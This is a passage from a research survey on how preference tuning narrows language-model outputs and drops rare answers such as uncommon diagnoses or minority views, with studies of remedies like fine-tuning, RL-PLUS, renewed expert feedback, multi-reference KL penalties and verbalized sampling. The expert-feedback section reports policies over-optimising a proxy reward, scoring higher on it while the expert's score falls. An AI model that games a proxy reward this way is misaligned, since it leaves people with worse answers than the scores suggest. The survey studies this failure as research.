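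Free-text answers support this reading. A model judge rated how well the answers followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12 but stayed above neutral, so the models could still argue for a view that they almost never chose when given two options. The quick recovery after recognition training also suggests that the models still had the knowledge, though Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts may partly explain the recovery. The trained default also did not persist in every run, and in one of the 12 it fell to 35%.

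A second experiment, on political survey questions, shows that failure to recognise a view cannot be the only reason that steering fails. Before training, Llama-3.1 recognised both groups' positions on only 13% of questions but could be steered to both on 46%. One-sided fine-tuning raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability to 31%. Recognition training still helped, raising recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%.

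The KL penalty protected steerability in some tests but not in others. In the DPO runs, steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 and fell below 25% with β at 0.05, although the default collapsed almost completely at every β. In the RLHF runs, a stronger penalty also slowed the loss of steerability on two-option questions, but in free text the average rating for following instructions was lower with β at 0.1 (4.31) than with β at 0.001 (5.38). Each setting had only one run per dimension and side, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

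Disagreement among raters did little to prevent the trained side from becoming the default. With β at 0.001, the trained side was the default on 92% of questions when the reward models were trained on unanimous labels, 93% when the labels were split 75/25, and still 70% when they were split 55/45.

Steering can show that a view is available, but one failed instruction does not show that it is missing, because another wording might work. Steering is harder to use for facts. Telling the model to consider a particular illness gives the answer away, so it tests whether the model can recognise a suggested diagnosis. Asking for several possible diagnoses avoids this problem.

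### Ranked lists in rare-disease diagnosis

Studies of diagnosis often report *top-1 accuracy*, the share of cases in which the model ranks the correct disease first, and *top-5 accuracy*, the share in which it ranks the disease among the first five. The difference between them is the share of cases in which the model lists the correct disease but ranks it second to fifth.

*Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (Schumacher, Naik and Kannan, 2025) tested GPT-4o on simulated conversations between patients and doctors, covering 575 rare diseases. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on published cases and on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose doctors could not identify their illness. All the models in the table answered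 without search tools.

| Model and cases | Ranked first | Ranked second to fifth | Not in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 3,403 simulated conversations | 29% | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4, 320 published cases | 33% | 15% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4, published cases of recently described or poorly indexed diseases | 11% | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-5.3, 515 patients from the network | 17% | 9% | 74% |

In all four groups, the correct disease was missing from the list more often than it was ranked too low. The rows are not a fair comparison of the models, because the cases differ in difficulty. The figures also do not show that a model can never name a disease missing from its top five, since that disease might be sixth or appear if someone asked again. A low rank is not always a mistake, because a good doctor would usually put a common disease first if it fit the symptoms equally well.

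GPT-4o's default choice of answers does not fully explain its omissions. When Schumacher and colleagues asked it to list rare candidates before making its final list, top-5 accuracy fell slightly, from 57% to 53%. When a smaller specialised model supplied the candidates, accuracy rose to 74%. GPT-4o could often use the right name when given it, but did not produce it unaided. However, the specialised model had an advantage because it was trained on conversations from the same simulator that produced the test cases.

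The newer results also point to missing knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 tools for searching medical databases and a written diagnostic procedure they had refined with clinicians. For the recently described or poorly indexed diseases, top-5 accuracy rose from 19% to 79%, so the model could evidently work with these diseases once it could look them up. On the network's patients, a version of the same system improved top-5 accuracy only from 26% to 32%, so missing facts don't explain all of the difficulty in complex cases.

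These percentages do not show how the models compare with doctors who read the same descriptions. GPT-5.3 put the correct disease first for 17% of the network's 515 patients. Standard medical care had diagnosed none of them, and the network's specialists later diagnosed all of them. These rates offer only a rough clinical benchmark, and neither is a fair comparison, because the study includes only patients for whom standard care failed and the network succeeded.

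Neither study isolates non-expert feedback as the cause of the missing diagnoses. Both test finished commercial models, so their results do not show whether a model could name more of these diseases before preference tuning. Sparse pretraining data is a strong rival explanation. If a disease appears in very few texts, the model may never have learned which symptoms go with it, which would also produce the poor results for poorly indexed diseases. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to tune two copies of one base model on the same pairs of responses, using specialists' choices for one copy and ordinary raters' choices for the other. If ordinary raters are responsible, only the copy tuned on their choices should become less likely to give the correct diagnosis.

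## Ways to restore missing answers

How to restore a missing answer depends on why it is missing. If a model has never learned which symptoms go with the rare illness, someone has to supply that knowledge. If the model has the knowledge but raters have marked the diagnosis down, better feedback may be enough. An answer that is only unlikely by default may need only a different training objective or prompt.

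### Fine-tuning on the target's own answers

The most direct remedy is supervised fine-tuning on answers from the experts the model should match. Training minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over those answers, where π is the model. This average equals KL(target ‖ π) plus the target's entropy. Training cannot change the entropy, so lowering the average brings the model closer to the target's whole distribution, including the rare answers.

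Fine-tuning also raises the probability of rare answers much faster than reinforcement learning does. Suppose training adjusts a separate score for each illness, and the model gives the correct but rare diagnosis a probability of 0.001. Fine-tuning on one written example of that diagnosis raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.001, or 0.999. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the correct diagnosis multiplies this increase by the diagnosis's probability, making it about 1,000 times smaller.

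Skobelev and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning also gives a model the right amount of diversity. They start from the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are the same, and divide the model's by the target's:

C(π) = Σ π(y | x)²

collision ratio = C(model) / C(target)

A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies more. The definition also works with a graded measure of similarity in place of exact matches. For any such measure between 0 and 1, they prove that

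|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

A model that is close to the target in KL divergence must therefore have about the right diversity, but the reverse is not true. A model that gives the common illness a probability of 0.95, the second one 0.04 and the rare one 0.01 has a collision ratio of exactly 1 relative to the specialist, who gives the rare illness 0.95. KL divergence is much more informative about coverage. If it is at most 0.1 nats, the model must name the rare illness at least 79% of the time.

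The experiments tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on questions from three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then gave a survey question and its answer options. The researchers calculated the chance that two of a model's answers matched and compared it with the share of pairs of real respondents in the same group who agreed.

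Before training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than those of the people they were meant to represent. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had a ratio close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on smaller datasets could increase the ratio. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before it came back down.

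A better test measures how much probability would have to move between answer options for the model to match the respondents. The median was between 32% and 76% before training and between 6% and 11% after training on the full datasets. So even Qwen3.5-2B, which had a nearly perfect collision ratio on the General Social Survey, started with about a third or more of its probability on the wrong options. The median after training was 19–28% when measured against respondents whose answers were not used in training or validation, although some of this is noise because few such respondents answered each question.

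The researchers tested the models on the same questions used in training, so these results show that a model can learn a population's answers to known questions, but not that it can predict the population's answers to new ones. The full datasets were also large, with 1.5 to 4.7 million answers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with CodeNet, a collection of programs people submitted to programming contests. They measured how similar two programs were in structure, ignoring variable names and comments. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers and the Gemma models were less varied. After fine-tuning, the four median ratios on the same problems moved from 0.74, 0.84, 1.04 and 1.64 to 0.92, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97. The comparison includes any program that Python can parse, even if it doesn't solve the problem, so the results are evidence about variety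 and not about correct solutions.

Fine-tuning can restore missing answers only if the examples come from the target population in the right proportions. To restore a rare diagnosis, the examples must come from specialists. A view that one person in 1,000 holds will appear only about three times in 3,000 answers.

### Outside solutions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also use outside answers. In *RL-PLUS*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 45,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model learned from seven of its own attempts and one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

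Adding an outside solution matters most when the model fails every time. The underlying algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from. If one outside solution earns a reward of 1 and seven failed attempts earn 0, the outside solution has an advantage of 2.6 and each failure has one of −0.4.

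Training on outside solutions can be unstable because the model would rarely have generated them itself. The usual importance-sampling weight is the model's probability for a token divided by the outside source's probability, and it can be huge. Dong and colleagues instead divide by the average of the outside source's probability and that of a recent version of the model. Because the recent version is similar to the current one, the weight cannot be much more than 2. They do not know the probabilities of DeepSeek-R1, their outside source, so they estimate them by averaging the recent model's probabilities with a uniform distribution.

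A second change gives more weight in training to tokens that the model is unlikely to produce by itself. It multiplies each token's advantage by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's current probability for that token. With γ at 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.99.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

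| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the outside solutions | 44.1 | 20.2 |
| GRPO without outside solutions | 45.5 | 17.2 |
| RL-PLUS | 53.4 | 29.1 |

The LLaMA result is the most interesting because ordinary reinforcement learning brought no improvement on average. RL-PLUS also continued to outperform the starting model as the number of attempts per problem grew, while GRPO's advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared. This is good evidence that outside solutions can prevent a model from losing the ability to solve problems it could solve before training, at least in mathematics.

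The results depend heavily on how training uses the outside solutions. With two simpler versions of the importance weight, the Qwen model averaged 41.7 and 44.6, worse than with no outside solutions. Removing the extra weight on unlikely tokens lowered the average from 53.4 to 50.9.

The method needs a source that has the answer, and this version also needs a program that can check it. For the rare illness, the outside solution would have to come from a specialist or a model that can identify the disease. A stronger model tuned on feedback from the same kind of raters might well miss the same diagnosis.

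### Renewed expert feedback

Sometimes the model can produce the expert's answer, but the reward model scores it too low. In that case the reward model has to improve, because resetting the reference policy does not correct a faulty reward.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, restored missing answers by returning to the expert during training. The policy trains against a proxy reward until *over-optimisation* begins, when the expert's score starts to fall while the proxy's score is still rising. The expert then comments on fresh responses, the researchers use these comments to update the proxy, and training continues. By contrast, the two-stage adapter uses expert data only once, after proxy training.

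The approach was tested on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both cases, the proxy was based on the same model as the policy. Training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 expert samples and raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the plans. The table shows what share of this improvement each method recovered and how many times fewer expert samples it used.

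| Proxy reward | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through written grading guidelines | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on a small number of expert comments and scores | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on a larger number | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Grading guidelines helped Qwen3-8B but gave Haiku 4.5 no benefit beyond that of the original proxy. Fine-tuning the proxy was much more effective. The fine-tuned proxies were also robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

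The expert's written comments were essential. A proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps after every update. Given the same amount of data, a proxy that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both. This is encouraging for fields where experts find it easier to explain what is wrong with an answer than to score it.

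Comments can also identify answers that are missing from every reply. If two replies both name the common illness, a specialist comparing them can only choose between them, but a specialist writing a comment can point out that both omit the rare illness. The proxy can then learn to reward the correct diagnosis before any reply in its training data names it. However, the policy must still produce the diagnosis to earn the reward, and at a probability of 0.001 it will do so in only about one in 1,000 replies.

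Ye and Benton measured average scores rather than coverage, but their results suggest that expert feedback alone does not preserve variety. When they continued to train directly on the expert's scores, the policy eventually produced only a narrow range of responses, and they had to stop the training manually.

The savings are also specific to these tasks, and each method was run only once or twice. The experts were language models, which can grade thousands of responses without tiring. A human expert would need 500 hours to write even 3,000 comments at ten minutes each.

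### A wider reference policy

The KL penalty can only preserve answers that the reference policy already gives. A developer with several models might therefore use all of them as references, hoping that some give answers the others miss. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact optimum for both directions of the KL divergence. The direction matters much more with several references than with one.

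With reverse KL, the usual choice, the objective subtracts a weighted average of the divergences from each reference. The optimum is the same as with a single combined reference, whose probabilities are a weighted geometric mean:

π_combined(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w · π₂(y | x)^(1−w)

With forward KL, the combined reference is an ordinary weighted average:

π_combined(y | x) = w · π₁(y | x) + (1 − w) · π₂(y | x)

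Suppose a general model gives the common illness its usual probability of 0.90, the second one 0.099 and the rare one 0.001, while a medical model gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The table shows how often the combined reference outputs the rare illness when both models have equal weight, and how that changes if the general model's probability for it is even lower.

| General model | Medical model | Geometric mean (reverse KL) | Average (forward KL) |
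|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 3.8% | 30% |
| 0.0001% | 60% | 0.12% | 30% |
| 0% | 60% | 0% | 30% |

Multiplying the two references' probabilities gives an answer zero probability if either reference does, however high the other's probability is. Averaging them keeps at least half of the medical model's 60%. Aminian and colleagues describe the reverse version as covering the intersection of the references' supports and the forward version as covering their union.

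The difference persists after preference tuning. If raters score the rare illness 2.2 points below the other two and β is 1, the optimal policy outputs it 0.4% of the time under reverse KL and 10% under forward KL. Part of this gap comes from the reference and part from the penalty. A developer could instead use the average of the two models as the only reference for an ordinary reverse KL penalty, which would give 4.6%.

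The theoretical guarantee improves more slowly with forward KL than with reverse KL. With n comparisons, the upper bound on the shortfall in the objective falls in proportion to 1/√n for forward KL and 1/n for reverse KL. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons with forward KL, instead of ten times as many. Because these are upper bounds, the practical difference may be smaller.

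Averaging reference models preserves their mistakes along with their knowledge. It also dilutes an answer that only one model gives. With ten equally weighted references, that answer keeps only a tenth of its original probability. Averaging also helps little if the models have the same gaps, which is a concern because they give similar answers to open-ended requests. The best additional reference is therefore a model that learned from different data, such as a medical model, rather than another general assistant.

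### Setting a target for each perspective

On contested questions, a model may have learned every view but express only the one with the highest reward. Rescaling the rewards balances individual responses rather than views, so Dierking and colleagues propose controlling the total share of each view instead.

For a given prompt, let p(s) be the probability that the model's response expresses perspective s, and let q(s) be the share that the developer wants. The policy maximises the usual objective under a constraint:

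maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

A smaller ε forces the model's mix of perspectives closer to the target. The constraint provably changes only how often each perspective appears. Among responses that express the same perspective, the relative probabilities stay the same as under ordinary RLHF, so better-written responses are still more likely.

When the constraint has an effect, it is equivalent to a penalty λ · KL(p ‖ q) of some strength λ. The optimal shares are then

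p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, with a = λ/(λ + β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer one view and 40% another, and the reference policy expresses both equally often. At β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF reduces the minority view to 2% of responses. With a 60/40 target, a λ of 0.1 raises this to 10%, and a λ of 1 raises it to 32%. If λ stays at 1, weakening the KL penalty by lowering β toward zero reduces the minority view's share only to about 31%, whereas under ordinary RLHF it would eliminate the view.

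The training method, *stance-distribution matching*, uses two language model judges. One checks whether a prompt involves the chosen value dimension, and the other rates where each response falls between the dimension's two sides, from 1 to 7. A response gains reward if its stance is less common than the target and loses reward if it is more common. For example, a stance that should make up 25% of responses but makes up only 5% gets a bonus of λ · ln 5, or about 1.6 at λ = 1.

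In two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side of one dimension and set a balanced target for another. In the first run, the model took the rewarded side by default on 97% of questions, up from 43%, and its divergence from the target on attitudes to authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24 nats. In the second, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence on individual versus group interests fell from 1.12 to 0.67 nats. Much of the second drop in divergence came from fewer neutral answers. In both runs, the model moved toward the target but remained some way from it.

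The theory sets a target for each prompt, but the training method pools responses over all relevant prompts because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could then satisfy a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, since users rarely repeat the same request. But someone looking for the minority view on a particular question might still never find it.

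The developer also has to choose a target. Survey results could supply the shares, but the developer must choose whose survey to use. Equal shares would give a fringe view as much space as a mainstream one. The method also balances only the differences that the judge's scale measures. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of targets to future work and treat it as partly a question about values, which seems right. A balanced target would be a mistake for a question with a correct answer, such as the diagnosis.

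### Separate control of entropy

A developer can also make the policy more varied without naming any perspectives. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −E[log π_ref(y | x)] − H(π)

The first term, the *cross-entropy*, is large when the policy gives responses that the reference policy finds unlikely. H(π) is the policy's entropy, so subtracting it rewards variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite a method by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) that controls the two terms separately. With a strength of b for the cross-entropy and a for the entropy, the optimum is

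π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(b/a) · exp(r(x, y)/a)

If a and b are equal, this is the ordinary RLHF solution. If a is larger than b, the reference probabilities become more even. For example, if the rewards are equal and a is twice b, the probability of the rare illness rises from 0.1% to 2.4%.

Like preference matching, however, the formula raises the probability of every unlikely answer, not just good ones. If the reference policy also gives 98 irrelevant illnesses a probability of one in a million each, their combined probability rises from 0.01% to 7%, more than that of the correct diagnosis. Controlling entropy separately is therefore most useful when bad answers reliably receive low rewards. It cannot restore an answer with zero reference probability unless b is zero, which removes the reference policy's influence.

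### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy because it requires no training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling* as a response to typicality bias. In this method, the model writes several answers in one response and states a probability for each. If a user asks for one diagnosis, the most typical response is the common illness. But a typical response to a request for five diagnoses with probabilities must include five different illnesses, so less common ones can appear.

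Suppose the rare illness appears in 40% of such lists, with a stated probability of 5%. Someone who reads the whole list would see it 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single answer. A program that picks one diagnosis from each list according to the stated probabilities would return it 2% of the time. The model writes these probabilities as part of its text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer or how likely each diagnosis is to be correct.

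The study behind Community Alignment, which similarly asked for several responses at once, suggests that the gains can be large when the model can already produce the alternatives.

Prompting fails when the model lacks the knowledge, which is probably why asking GPT-4o to list rare candidates first did not help it with rare diseases. After one-sided training, a model may also need recognition training before it responds to requests for other views.

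### Stories that still follow the same pattern

Even when a remedy increases measured diversity, the responses may remain alike in ways the measure does not detect. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, examined stories by models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The stories still became alike in their emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and type of opening. According to the paper, earlier work judged such methods by differences in wording and embeddings. Its preliminary explanation is that raters' choices contain implicit preferences for certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies.

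Methods that reward variety in general can fail to restore missing answers. For example, a model that writes stories can increase its entropy by changing names, settings and phrasing while every story still moves from loss to hope.

Stance-distribution matching could in principle set a target for emotional arcs, but only after someone notices that the arcs are too similar and builds a judge to classify them. Fine-tuning on human stories does not require anyone to identify the pattern first, because the stories already contain the human mix of arcs and openings. The bound by Skobelev and colleagues also applies here, since it holds for any measure of similarity, including whether two stories have the same arc.

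For long texts, however, the bound is informative only if the KL divergence per token is very small, because the divergence adds up over all the tokens in a response and the total must be below 1 nat. A 1,000-token story would need an average of less than 0.001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 10 nats, and the bound would allow every one of the model's stories to have the same arc.
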